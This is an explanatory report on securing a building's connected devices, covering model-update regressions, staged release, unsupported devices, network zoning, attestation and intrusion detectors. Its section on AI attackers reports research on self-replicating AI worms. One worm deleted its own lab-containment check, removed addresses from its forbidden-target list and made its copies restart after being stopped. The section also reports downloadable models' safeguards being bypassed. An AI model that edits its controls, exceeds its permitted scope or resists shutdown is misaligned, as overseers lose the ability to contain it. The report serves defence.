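Even when the format and meaning of the output stay the same, an update that improves a model on average can break cases the old one handled. Researchers call these negative flips. If the old occupancy model was right on 900 of 1,000 test evenings, and the new one corrects 60 of its mistakes but makes 30 new ones, the new model is right on 930 evenings and has a negative flip rate of 3%. Across 200 flats, about six households an evening would see a new failure.

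*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that negative flips are most likely when an update adds categories. A camera updated to recognise dogs may start to mistake a crawling child for a dog.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises several ways makers can reduce the damage. They can train the new model partly to imitate the old one, cap the negative flip rate during training, or combine several models. They can also keep the old model on the device and choose between the two models' answers case by case, though a thermostat may not have enough memory for both.

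Most of these remedies are designed for a maker that has both models and can take the old one into account when training the new one. A hub maker has less control when its input changes because a camera maker retrained a model. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies a comparable case in systems that look up documents to answer questions. It replaces the search component with an independently trained one and counts the queries that worked before the change but fail after it.

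Predicting the failures doesn't seem to work reliably. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested warning signs for language models that take little compute, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two versions' answers, and found none that worked everywhere. The maker of a hub that runs on a language model therefore has to keep a collection of requests that must not fail and try them all on each new version.

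### Testing versions together

Testing every combination of versions is impractical, because if each of the five makers has three versions in use, there are 243. The influence map reduces the number, since only devices joined by an arrow need testing together. Cameras and hubs, thermostats and hubs, and hubs and locks make three pairs with nine combinations each, or 27 tests. Testing in pairs would miss a fault that appears only when three particular versions run together, so the manager should also test the complete chain in one flat, using the most common versions.

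The pass mark for a mixed system should be based on how well the system it replaces performed. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) applies such a test to models that turn pictures and text into lists of numbers and search by comparing those lists. A new model counts as compatible if its queries, run against a collection that the old model processed, get better results than the old model's queries did. A hub that stores old descriptions of residents' faces could test a camera's new model the same way.

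This test uses an average, so it can miss negative flips, which the study also counts. For the building, a new camera model should pass only if the old hub's predictions are at least as accurate as before and the hub makes no new mistakes in a short list of dangerous cases, such as a sleeping resident or a child at home alone.

Each device should state its software version, model version and output format version so that other devices can use its results. A hub should reject data in a format it doesn't support instead of trying to interpret it. A maker that wants to change what a number means should add a new field and keep sending the old one for a published period. In the example, the camera would send both the number of movements and the number of people until the hub's maker had retrained the hub's model.

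### Staged release

A staged release sends an update to a few devices first, waits, and continues only if they still work. How many devices the first stage needs depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault affects a fraction p of homes, the chance that at least one of n test homes shows it is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault affects one home in 20, a test in ten homes has a 40% chance of revealing it, and a test in 50 homes has a 92% chance. A single building is too small to catch rare faults reliably, so the maker should stage releases across all its customers. The manager can still hold back most flats for a day. The flats updated first should include unusual households, like the night worker's, because identical flats would all pass or fail together.

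Someone also has to monitor how a bad model in one maker's device affects other makers' devices. A camera with a bad model keeps sending counts without crashing, so its maker sees healthy devices while the hubs make more mistakes. The useful warning signs, such as residents overriding the locks more often, appear in another maker's product, so the makers need an agreed way to report them to each other.

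### When going back reopens a flaw

Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a bad update. A common design gives the device two storage areas, one for the running version and one for the new one. If the new version fails to start, the device restarts with the old version, without anyone having to visit it.

Version counters block rollback attacks, in which an attacker installs an older version to bring back its flaws, but they also stop a device from undoing a faulty update. The usual compromise is a separate security number that the maker raises only when an update closes a serious flaw. The device may return to any version whose security number is no lower than the highest it has recorded.

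Suppose version 7 of the camera's software has a flaw that lets attackers in, and version 8 fixes it but comes with a model that miscounts people. Returning to version 7 would restore the correct counts but reopen the flaw, and the camera would be in more danger than before the update because attackers can now locate the flaw from the published fix. The maker should instead release version 9, which combines the repaired software with the old model. The maker can do this quickly if the software and model are separate files and there is a list of tested, permitted combinations, but it will be slow if everything has to be rebuilt.

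Restoring an old model can also reopen a flaw that the maker had fixed by retraining, such as a backdoor or a weakness to printed patches, so models need their own security number. The manager should check which other devices have adapted since the update, because a hub retrained on counts from the camera's new model may fail when the camera returns to its old one.

### Updating everything at once or spreading it out

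Rushed updates can cause widespread failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its software on Windows computers around the world. The file contained new detection rules, not new program code. One rule referred to a 21st input value when the program supplied only 20, so the program read memory it shouldn't have and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many crashed again at every restart until somebody repaired them by hand. Airlines and hospitals in several countries cancelled flights and appointments.

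The file came from CrowdStrike itself, so signatures and version counters didn't protect against it. Customers could choose to run an older version of the program, but that setting didn't cover rule files, which went to everyone at once. Like a rule file, a model update is data that a program reads, and makers may be tempted to test it less thoroughly than code. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to only 1% of the affected machines in the first hour, about 85,000 would have crashed.

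In the table above, most devices are still exposed when the exploit arrives, so makers have good reason to release fixes quickly. They can still be cautious, because a release that reaches 1% of devices in the first hour, 10% by the next day and the rest the day after adds only two days. Where a fix takes 181 days to reach the device, as on the Pixel phones, two more days make almost no difference, and the maker would gain far more by starting the release sooner. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker can shorten each stage to a few hours. A model update that only improves accuracy can be released over weeks.

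Updates should also be staggered across makers. The hubs and the locks shouldn't update on the same night, because each limits the harm the other can do. Nor should two sensors that the hub uses to confirm each other's reports. Security fixes shouldn't be held back by any added wait, and a lock whose update fails should still work with an ordinary key.

### Devices whose maker has stopped support

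Many devices outlive their updates. Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues (2025) surveyed 993 people in five EU countries for *Regulating Smart Device Support Periods*. On average, respondents expected a smartwatch to last 4.8 years and a smart thermostat 10.4. If the thermostat's maker supported it for five years, the minimum that EU law will generally require, it would spend about half its life without fixes. Buyers can seldom find out in advance how long support will last. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission checked 184 smart products for *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting*, and nearly 89% of the product pages gave no support period.

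Owners rarely react when support ends. It accounted for only 5% of the reasons that Kustosch and colleagues' respondents gave for giving up a device. Attackers, however, exploit unsupported devices. VulnCheck's *Exploring the Network Edge* (2026) examined 181 flaws in routers, firewalls and similar equipment that it had added to its list of exploited flaws in 2025. Of these, 42.5% affected products that had lost support or probably had. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, used 35 of the flaws, and 21 of those (60%) affected such products. Many flaws also come to light only after the maker has retired the device, as did 328 of the 467 combinations of device and flaw that Tay and colleagues confirmed.

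A maker may be unable to fix a device it no longer supports. Botnets exploited a flaw in Edimax cameras that had been out of support for more than ten years. According to SC Media, Edimax said it couldn't patch the cameras because it no longer had the source code or the tools to build it.

The manager first has to identify the unsupported devices. If the maker gives no end-of-support date, VulnCheck's rule of thumb is reasonable. It says that a product with no update for two years has probably reached the end of support. The next step depends on what the device can reach on the influence map. An unsupported lock or hub needs replacing. A thermostat that still works as a plain thermostat can stay in use without a network connection. If a device has to stay connected, the manager should follow Forescout's advice for vulnerable industrial converters and keep it off the internet, on a separate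 part of the network where it can communicate only with the equipment that needs it.

Isolating the device has to cover learning as well as network traffic. The server should stop accepting the device's contributions, and the hubs should treat its readings as unconfirmed, because nobody will fix the next flaw that lets an attacker forge them.

Replacement firmware written by volunteers can extend a device's life, but it often lacks automatic updates and rollback protection, so it suits a manager who will keep maintaining it. Unplugging is the better choice for 200 TV boxes that nobody looks after. Owners should erase retired devices and remove their access before passing them on, since about a quarter of the discontinued devices in Kustosch and colleagues' survey had been sold or given away.

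## Attackers that use AI against connected devices

The building's 200 neglected TV boxes are typical of the devices that criminals collect into botnets. Criminals have been able to do this for years without AI because millions of devices had the same few weaknesses. AI helps them most where devices differ, since it lets one piece of malware generate a separate attack for each kind.

### From Mirai to AI worms

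The Mirai botnet, which made attacks on connected devices famous, appeared in 2016. It spread by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords on cameras, routers and video recorders, and at its peak it controlled around 600,000 devices. In October 2016, attackers used Mirai to flood Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for hours. Mirai's creators had already published its code, so other criminals could build their own versions.

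Later botnets were larger. Kimwolf infected more than 2 million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes and cheap routers, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

An ordinary worm, such as Mirai, is self-spreading malware that carries a fixed list of weaknesses to exploit, so repairing those weaknesses stops it. An AI worm uses a model to find flaws instead of relying on a fixed list, so a device is safe from it only if the model can't find and exploit any flaw in that device.

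Attackers can benefit from AI without building a worm. In an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, an AI agent carried out 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for only four to six decisions per campaign. Anthropic could cut the attackers off because they used Claude, which it runs on its own servers. It couldn't cut off someone running a downloaded model.

Downloadable models have also become much better at this work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete working attacks by itself. Anthropic had announced its own first model with this ability only five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which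 sells competing models, but they cite a US government assessment that also rated GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities highly.

### A worm that plans each attack separately

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed test of an AI worm. The researchers built the worm around an unmodified downloadable model from 2025 and released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. These imitated Linux and Windows computers and several connected devices, including a camera, a smart-home gateway, a printer and an industrial sensor. The worm had no advance information about the network's layout or flaws. It ran without human help in 15 trials of seven days each.

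On average, the worm correctly identified flaws on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. Guan and colleagues report that it took full control of 73.8% of the network, but the correct figure is 70%. They appear to have divided 23.1 by the 31.3 machines whose flaws the worm had identified, instead of by all 33. Their other headline figure is correct: the worm copied itself to 61.8% of the network.

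Individual attempts often failed, as the totals for all 15 runs show.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begun | 954 | |
| Right flaw identified | 785 | 82% |
| Full control gained | 346 | 44% |
| New copy running | 306 | 88% |

When the worm identified the right flaw but failed to exploit it, faulty attack code was the cause 66% of the time. The model's approach was generally correct, but there were mistakes in how it was carried out.

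The worm made up for this by trying again, often from a different infected machine. It gained full control in 36% of attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one in three tries would succeed 74% of the time. They aren't independent, because a machine that resists one attempt is more likely to resist the next, but repetition still made an unreliable attacker fairly effective. In one run illustrated in the paper, the worm reached 27 machines, including the camera, gateway, printer and sensor.

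Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. The team gave the worm access to published information about these flaws, including instructions for exploiting two of them, and it gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. This matters for the patch gap because an attacker can add information about a new flaw to such a worm's reference material without retraining the model. Human attackers can be just as quick. Guan and colleagues report that attackers were using one of the three flaws within ten hours of its disclosure.

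### How weak devices borrow reasoning

A camera can't run the worm's language model, which needs a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which meet this requirement, cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each.

The worm therefore installs its model on infected computers that have a suitable GPU. A copy of the worm on a camera sends its observations to one of these computers, where the model chooses the next action for the camera to carry out. If that computer becomes overloaded or unavailable, the camera's requests go to another infected computer with a GPU. This lets the attacker use a cheap device as a position inside the network without running the model on it.

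The main runs by Guan and colleagues don't test their conclusion that the worm has no single point whose removal would stop it. Five of the 33 machines were supposed to have GPUs, but the team had too few for 15 simultaneous runs, so a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the simulated network handled all the reasoning. Every request travelled back through the chain of copies to the machine where the infection began. Disconnecting that machine would presumably have left all the copies unable to plan.

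The team tested the missing step separately, using real GPUs and giving the worm administrator access from the start. The worm installed the model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%. When it only had to launch a copy that used a model hosted elsewhere, it succeeded in 30 of the 32. The design therefore works in principle, but nobody has shown how fast such a worm would spread if it had to find all its own computing power.

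No machine in the apartment building could run this model, so a worm of this design would need a connection to outside computers to attack the building's devices. The manager could watch for that connection, because a door camera has no ordinary reason to keep exchanging messages with an unfamiliar computer.

### Infected devices that learn from each other

The worm's copies share what they find, so all of them can use a password discovered on one machine, and each new copy gets data on which targets remain. This is shared learning as this report uses the term, but it benefits the attacker.

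In one run, which the team left out of its results, someone had mistakenly packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm's code. A copy found the passwords and shared them with the others, and the worm spread much faster. After 80 hours, the team stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and infected the network again. Cleaning the devices in the building would therefore achieve little if even one stayed infected and the passwords weren't changed.

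Shared notes can also help malware cope with unfamiliar hardware. 量子位 reports that Anthropic's researchers had AI agents install a model on new machines, with each generation passing its troubleshooting notes to the next. This raised the success rate from 45% to as much as 84%. With that increase, the chance that five installations in a row succeed at the first attempt rises from about 2% to about 42%.

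An attacker may therefore have only five problems to solve to take over the apartment building's 1,000 devices. Once one copy of the attacker's AI has worked out how to take over a TV box, taking over the other 199 requires little further reasoning. A mixture of makers still slows the attacker down, but the protection depends on the number of different products, so adding more devices of the same kind doesn't increase it.

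Defenders can also exploit the sharing. The manager could leave a false password on a few devices, one that opens nothing and that no resident would use. If a copy of the malware found the password and passed it on, any attempt to log in with it would reveal the intrusion. This old technique should work especially well against malware that tries every password it finds across the whole network. Guan and colleagues list systematic password reuse among their worm's most recognisable behaviours.

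### A language model on fifteen TV boxes

Guan and colleagues' worm needs expensive chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether household devices could do the reasoning themselves. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, estimate that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across products such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes.

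Researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and connected them on one local network. Each box had four gigabytes of memory, far too little to run a model with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model between the boxes, with two layers on each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 500-token plan would take about 21 minutes. The test shows that such hardware can run a capable model. It does not show that an AI could take over the boxes, because the researchers set them up themselves.

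量子位 reports the researchers' estimate that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with 2 million devices, could run about 133,000 copies of the model and produce 80,000 tokens a second, roughly as many as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. At the measured speed, those copies would produce about 52,000. The researchers may have assumed that each group of boxes handles more than one request at a time. The building's 200 TV boxes could run 13 copies, which together would produce about five tokens a second.

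In a second test, an AI had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. An AI with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. The nine included a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, a Mac and a small developer board, so the result is weaker evidence about ovens and door locks than it may seem. The test still shows that a small model can deal with the incompatible drivers and missing software that usually defeat automatic installation.

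The third test came closest to a complete worm. GLM-5.2, a larger downloadable model, had to spread an 8-billion-parameter model across eight emulated Android devices behind a firewall. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But the researchers had left the devices' debug port, a connection meant for developers, open without authentication. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that they therefore treat the results as an upper bound. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Reuters, 2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps.

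The model that GLM-5.2 installed was much smaller than GLM-5.2. A self-sufficient worm would have to plan its attacks using the same model it copied. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps separately but make mistakes when they have to do them all in order. Saxton quotes their conclusion that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

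### Whether small models will catch up

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Worms that carry their own small models might become possible soon after that. However, the test includes an open debug port, so passing it wouldn't show that a small model can compromise devices without one.

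Other evidence suggests that small models are improving quickly. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could break into a computer through a flaw in a web application and install a model and a copy of the agent there. Qwen3.5, with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts. The newer Qwen3.6, with only 27 billion, succeeded in 33%. The best commercial model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 81%, although it copied Qwen's parameters, not its own. Even the 27-billion-parameter model ran on a data-centre chip, so these results support the forecast about small models' skill more than the idea that they could run on a TV box.

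Models small enough for a single cheap device are much less capable than larger ones. Saxton installed a 1-billion-parameter model on a home computer with four gigabytes of memory that already controlled some lights. The model received three rules and a list of three devices it was allowed to operate. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. One evening's test in one home proves little, but an attacker relying on such a model would probably waste much effort on similar mistakes.

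Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one infected TV box could become 200 in about 23 days, or in about 53 days if it doubled weekly. A worm with a fixed attack can cover a network far faster, but even weekly doubling would be fast enough for the infection to spread through TV boxes that nobody updates.

### How realistic the experiments are

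Sceptics have good reason to doubt that these worms would do as well outside a laboratory. Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat "less novel than it seems" in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. The strongest doubts concern the flaws in the test networks, the absence of defenders, the traffic a worm creates and the speed of household hardware.

Guan and colleagues planted at least one flaw in every machine in their network, and every machine could reach every other. In a real network, a worm would waste time on devices it couldn't break into. Each week-long run included about 64 attempts. At that rate, trying each of the building's 1,000 devices once would take about 16 weeks, although a worm with more computing power could go faster.

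This objection is stronger for a well-run company than for a building full of consumer devices. Tay and colleagues found that many routers and cameras have known flaws even with their latest firmware. Guan and colleagues also cite a test on a working company network with no planted flaws, where ARTEMIS, an AI system that looks for weaknesses, did better than nine of ten professional testers. ARTEMIS relied on large commercial models and didn't copy itself, so the test supports the claim that AI can find real flaws but doesn't show how well a worm would spread.

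The laboratory network also had no antivirus software, no active firewall and nobody monitoring it. An office with a security team would probably have noticed the worm, which made no attempt to hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence that AI malware can adapt than that it can avoid detection. But home networks commonly lack these defenses too. Cameras and TV boxes seldom run security software, and most residents never look at their router's logs.

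Copying a model creates unusual traffic. The 1-billion-parameter model that Saxton used is a 768-megabyte file, and an 8-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter is about four gigabytes. A four-gigabyte download would stand out immediately on a thermostat, but it might go unnoticed on a TV box, which downloads that much whenever somebody watches a long film. Zhou and Freeman add that a worm could download its model from a public website instead of sending it from one victim to the next. The manager could still spot this, since a TV box has no need to visit a website that distributes AI models.

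The worm could also learn to hide. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have helped it do so, and warn that a criminal could use the same model to plan ways of avoiding detection. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it, and hiding would make an already slow worm even slower.

Slow hardware is the best reason to doubt that TV boxes will soon run worms of their own. Guan and colleagues' worm needed hundreds of answers from its model for each target. If a group of 15 boxes needed 300 answers of 500 tokens each, one target would take about four and a half days, not counting the time to process the results of the worm's actions. A second copy of the model would need 15 more boxes. The worm could reuse a successful attack on identical boxes, which would avoid most of the reasoning, but the first attack on each new kind of device would be very slow. Better small models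 would reduce the number of answers needed and the number of boxes in each group.

These objections apply mainly to worms that run an AI model on household devices. An attacker can instead run GLM-5.3 on a rented or stolen computer and direct it at the building from outside, which doesn't require a TV box to run a model or a four-gigabyte file to cross the network. A defender should prepare for that attack now and treat the self-sufficient TV-box worm as a possibility for the next few years.

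### Preparing for an attacker that adapts

A manager can identify the flaw an ordinary worm uses and repair it first, but an AI worm can switch between flaws, so the manager has to reduce the total number of usable ones. The manager should first remove devices that will never receive another repair, because an adaptable attacker can keep trying to break into them. Every device also needs its own password, so that a password found on one won't work on the others.

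Security controls should run somewhere the worm can't reach. Guan and colleagues' worm edited its own code several times to get around local safety measures. It removed addresses from a list of machines it was forbidden to attack, and deleted a check meant to stop it from running outside the laboratory. In two runs it arranged for its copies to restart after someone stopped them. Nobody had asked it to do any of this. The team still contained the worm because the main controls were outside the virtual machines. In the building, a rule on the router will still work after a worm has taken over a camera, but a security app on the camera may not.

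In the experiments, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, which is slow enough to give defenders time to respond. An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it within that period, so alerts should go to a person or company paid to do so. The warning signs include a device trying passwords on its neighbours, contacting unfamiliar computers or downloading far more than usual. Guan and colleagues expect the available time to shrink as models become faster. Defenders may already have less than five days, since a well-equipped attacker could use a better model than the one in the experiments.

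Defenders can use the same tools. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave early access to a model that could build complete attacks to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Makers should benefit most from such models, because they have their products' source code and can change it. The building's manager can only find a flaw, report it and wait for the maker's update.

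AI attackers also weaken one of the earlier defences against poisoning, taking the median across makers, which works only while attackers control a single maker's devices. That was a reasonable assumption when breaking into each new product took a lot of separate work, but a worm that can move from cameras to thermostats makes it less safe. The server should therefore stop changing the shared model as soon as signs of intrusion appear in two makers' products, and the hubs should go back to the last version from before the first sign.

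## Limiting and reversing the damage from a compromised device

Suppose an attacker has taken over the camera in flat 12 despite every precaution. The attacker can use it to break into other devices, send the hub false movement counts and submit harmful contributions to the occupancy model. A firewall can block many of the break-ins, but it has to let the counts and contributions through, so those need other limits.

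### Dividing the building into zones

A zone is a group of devices that can contact each other freely but can contact anything outside only if the router allows it. The manager could create one zone per flat, so that the hijacked camera could reach the thermostat, hub, lock and TV box in flat 12 but no other camera. One zone for each kind of device would be tidier, because all the cameras need the same rules, but it would be less safe, because 200 cameras with the same flaws could then reach each other.

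One zone per flat cuts the number of possible one-way connections between the building's devices from 999,000 to 4,000, plus any exceptions the manager allows. An infection can leave the flat only through those exceptions. Whether it keeps spreading depends on a simple product:

average new infections per infected device = devices within reach × chance of breaking into each

If each device can reach 12 others and malware succeeds against 20% of them, each infected device infects 2.4 more on average. The infection grows, with 2.4 new cases in the first step, 5.8 in the second and 14 in the third. If each device can reach only 4 others, the average is 0.8 and every step is smaller than the last. Counting the first device, the expected total is

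1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 devices

At a 20% success rate, the infection dies out if each device can reach fewer than five others. The limit is much tighter for malware that keeps trying, as the AI worm in the laboratory did, because three independent attempts at 20% have a 49% chance of at least one success.

| Devices within reach | New infections, one attempt each | New infections, three attempts each |
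|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.98 |

The calculation assumes that none of a device's contacts is already infected and that nobody removes infections, so real infections should spread more slowly. Two other simplifications can make it underestimate the damage. It gives every device the same number of contacts, but some have far more than the average, such as a server that all 600 training devices use. It also gives every device the same independent 20% chance of infection. The real chance may be close to 100% for one model of camera and zero for everything else, and a zone containing all the cameras would then lose every one of them. The damage therefore depends as much on which devices a compromised device can reach as on how many.

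### Letting makers declare whom a device may contact

The router also needs rules for traffic within each flat and to the internet. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, set out a standard way for makers to supply them, known as MUD or RFC 8520. Their example is a light bulb, which needs to contact the service that controls it but has no reason to contact a printer. For the camera, MUD would work like this:

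1. The camera joins the network and announces a web address.
2. The building's MUD manager, a program that works with the router, downloads a signed file from that address and checks the signature.
3. The file lists the camera's permitted contacts, either as named internet services or as classes such as "my controller". The MUD manager matches the classes to actual devices.
4. The router or Wi-Fi access point blocks everything else.

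The camera's MUD file might permit connections only to its maker's cloud, the training server and the hub. The hijacked camera could then no longer attack the lock directly. MUD can also protect a device that will never receive another update, because it can block access to a flaw without repairing it.

The files are suggestions, and the manager should read them before applying them. One of the standard's classes, "same manufacturer", would let the camera contact the other 199 and undo the separation between flats. If only the router at the edge of the building enforces the files' rules, two devices on the same Wi-Fi may still be able to attack each other. Lear and colleagues warn that infections can then spread among all the devices that communicate without protection.

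MUD helps least with the riskiest devices. It doesn't suit products that contact many different services, as TV boxes probably do. Makers that neglect updates are also unlikely to maintain a MUD file. For the TV boxes, the manager could write a simpler rule that lets them reach the internet but no other device in the building.

A hijacked device can also misidentify itself. If the TV box announced a hub's web address, it might gain access to the lock. *FIDEM* (2026) notes that false announcements can lead the network to apply overly permissive rules and let an attacker move from device to device. To prevent this, Lear and colleagues propose granting extra access only to devices that prove their identity, for example with a certificate.

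Few products use MUD so far. In *From Source Code to Network Profile*, Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to the difficulty of writing accurate files, because knowledge of what a device contacts may be spread across several of the manufacturer's teams. Tools can derive a file from recorded traffic, but one of them needs four to six months of recordings and may still miss rare events. For example, if a thermostat contacts a backup server only when the main one fails, and no failure occurs during recording, the thermostat would be blocked from reaching the backup. If the device was already compromised during recording, the file would permit the attacker's traffic.

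Lotto and colleagues' tool, AutoMUD, searches source code for network connections instead. It produced the expected file for a collection containing three common networking programs, a much easier test than a complete commercial camera. Device makers would have to run it, since building managers don't have the source code.

### What attestation can and can't confirm

MUD limits what a device can contact but does not check whether an attacker controls the device. Attestation provides some evidence about that. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes three roles. The attester is the device under examination, the verifier assesses its evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide what to allow.

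In the camera, code in read-only memory would compute a hash of the start-up program before running it. The start-up program would do the same for the operating system, which could then check the camera's software and model. The camera would sign the results and send them to the verifier, which would compare them with values from the maker. Because each layer checks the next before starting it, malware in a later layer can't erase the record that it was loaded.

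The relying party can be the router, the training server or another device. For example, the lock could accept commands only from a hub that had recently passed the check. A camera that failed could lose every connection except the one to its maker's update service. Birkholz and colleagues also describe a watchdog, a protected timer that restarts a device into a known good state if the timer stops receiving fresh proof of the device's health. This would help against malware that blocks updates.

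Birkholz and colleagues define success as being in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and that qualification matters for a device that learns. If the shared model contains a backdoor, the hashes a camera accurately reports will still match those of the software its maker approved and the model the server sent. Checks made at start-up can also miss an attacker who later takes over a running program without changing its files.

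### Limits that the model can't change

Some protection should therefore hold even if the model gives the worst possible answer. The simplest kind is a fixed range. For example, a thermostat could accept any temperature from its model between 16 and 24 degrees and ignore anything else.

The Simplex design, from control engineering, pairs a complex controller with one simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. The complex controller runs the system most of the time, and a small decision program switches to the simple one before the complex one can cause harm.

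The decision program has to switch to the simple controller early enough to keep the device within safe limits. Suppose a flat must never fall below 8 degrees, because its pipes might freeze in the coldest corners. It loses at most 1 degree an hour, the program checks every 10 minutes, and the heating takes 30 minutes to have an effect. The temperature could fall for 40 minutes, or by 0.67 degrees, before it started to rise. The simple controller must therefore take over at 8.67 degrees or higher, and 9 degrees would leave a small margin. It should then keep control until somebody has investigated, because a poisoned model would probably make the same mistake again.

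The simple controller protects against a bad model, but if it runs on the same processor as the model, an attacker who has taken over the thermostat may be able to switch it off. The controller needs its own chip or a protected part of the main one, and a temperature sensor that the main software can't alter. Ordinary model updates shouldn't be able to change the controller either.

A safe default is harder to choose for a lock, because an unlocked door can let in a burglar and a door that won't open can kill someone in a fire. The inside handle should therefore always work mechanically. The lock could also bolt itself five minutes after the door closes, whatever the hub predicts. This rule would have stopped the burglar who fooled the hub with a television, but residents who step out without a key or code will occasionally lock themselves out.

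Devices should apply similar rules when they lose contact with the hub or the internet. An attacker can cut that contact by jamming the Wi-Fi, so losing it must never give anyone more access.

| Device | What it should do when cut off | Limit that always applies |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Bolt itself after the door closes, accept a key or stored code, ignore remote commands | The inside handle opens the door |
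| Thermostat | Follow a stored schedule using its own sensor | Keep the flat above its minimum temperature and below its maximum |
| Camera | Record locally and mark its readings as late when it reconnects | Never unlock anything by itself |
| Hub | Stop acting on predictions that depend on missing sensors | Never override the limits in the lock and thermostat |

### How well detectors work on an unfamiliar network

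These limits slow the damage, but someone still has to notice that the camera is compromised. Many detectors look for suspicious network traffic. Their published accuracy often exceeds 95%, usually in tests on the same network that supplied their training data.

In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained four small models on one set of attack and ordinary traffic and tested them on two other sets without retraining. The F1 score in the table combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect detector scores 1.

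| Test data | F1 score | Alarms that were real | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network | 0.97 | 99% | 95% |
| Network of 104 connected devices | 0.18–0.28 | 11–18% | 46–61% |
| Industrial network | 0.09–0.13 | 5–7% | 67–98% |

The model that caught 98% of attacks on the industrial network did so by flagging about 99% of all traffic. The models had learned signs of attack that were specific to the first network. One model's strongest sign, a missing destination port, appeared in 40.5% of attack traffic on that network but in less than 0.5% on either of the other two.

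Training on examples from the new network helped some models much more than others. One needed 14,805 labelled examples to raise its score from 0.17 to 0.64, and another never improved. A building's manager is unlikely to have thousands of labelled attacks. The models received only 16 coarse facts about each piece of traffic, so detectors given more detail might transfer better. But *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar failure, with 38% accuracy on a second dataset when the models used the seven features the two datasets shared. *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems* (Alotaibi, 2025) covers more than forty studies and finds that methods for making such systems more robust are often limited to particular datasets or attacks.

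An anomaly detector avoids part of this problem by learning what is normal for one device and flagging departures from it. It needs no examples of attacks and can train on the network it will protect. But it may miss the most important attack here, in which a hijacked camera poisons the occupancy model, because the camera still sends a file of the usual size to the usual server at the usual time.

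### Attackers who know about the detector

Attackers can also alter their traffic to look ordinary. When Hakim and colleagues used an attack program to alter the inputs to four models, two fell from about 95% accuracy to 6%, and the other two fell to about half. They tested only 100 examples, and the program changed the numbers given to the models rather than real network packets, so some of the altered inputs may be impossible to send over a network.

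In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) studied an attack that changes only the time between packets. They built two extra detectors to catch the altered timing. One caught 99.7% of the disguised traffic and raised two false alarms in 39,058 samples of undisguised traffic. It caught 24% to 28% of disguised scans involving one smart light bulb, its weakest result.

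The attacker in these tests didn't know about the extra detectors, both of which examine only timing. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker could alter something else. Their experiments also cast doubt on the original attack, because most of the disguise disappeared when they saved the disguised traffic as ordinary packets, with times rounded to whole microseconds. It is therefore unclear how well the attack or the detectors would work on a real network against an opponent who adapts. An alarm is a good reason to investigate a device, but a lack of alarms is weak evidence that the device is safe.

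### Quarantine without helping the attacker

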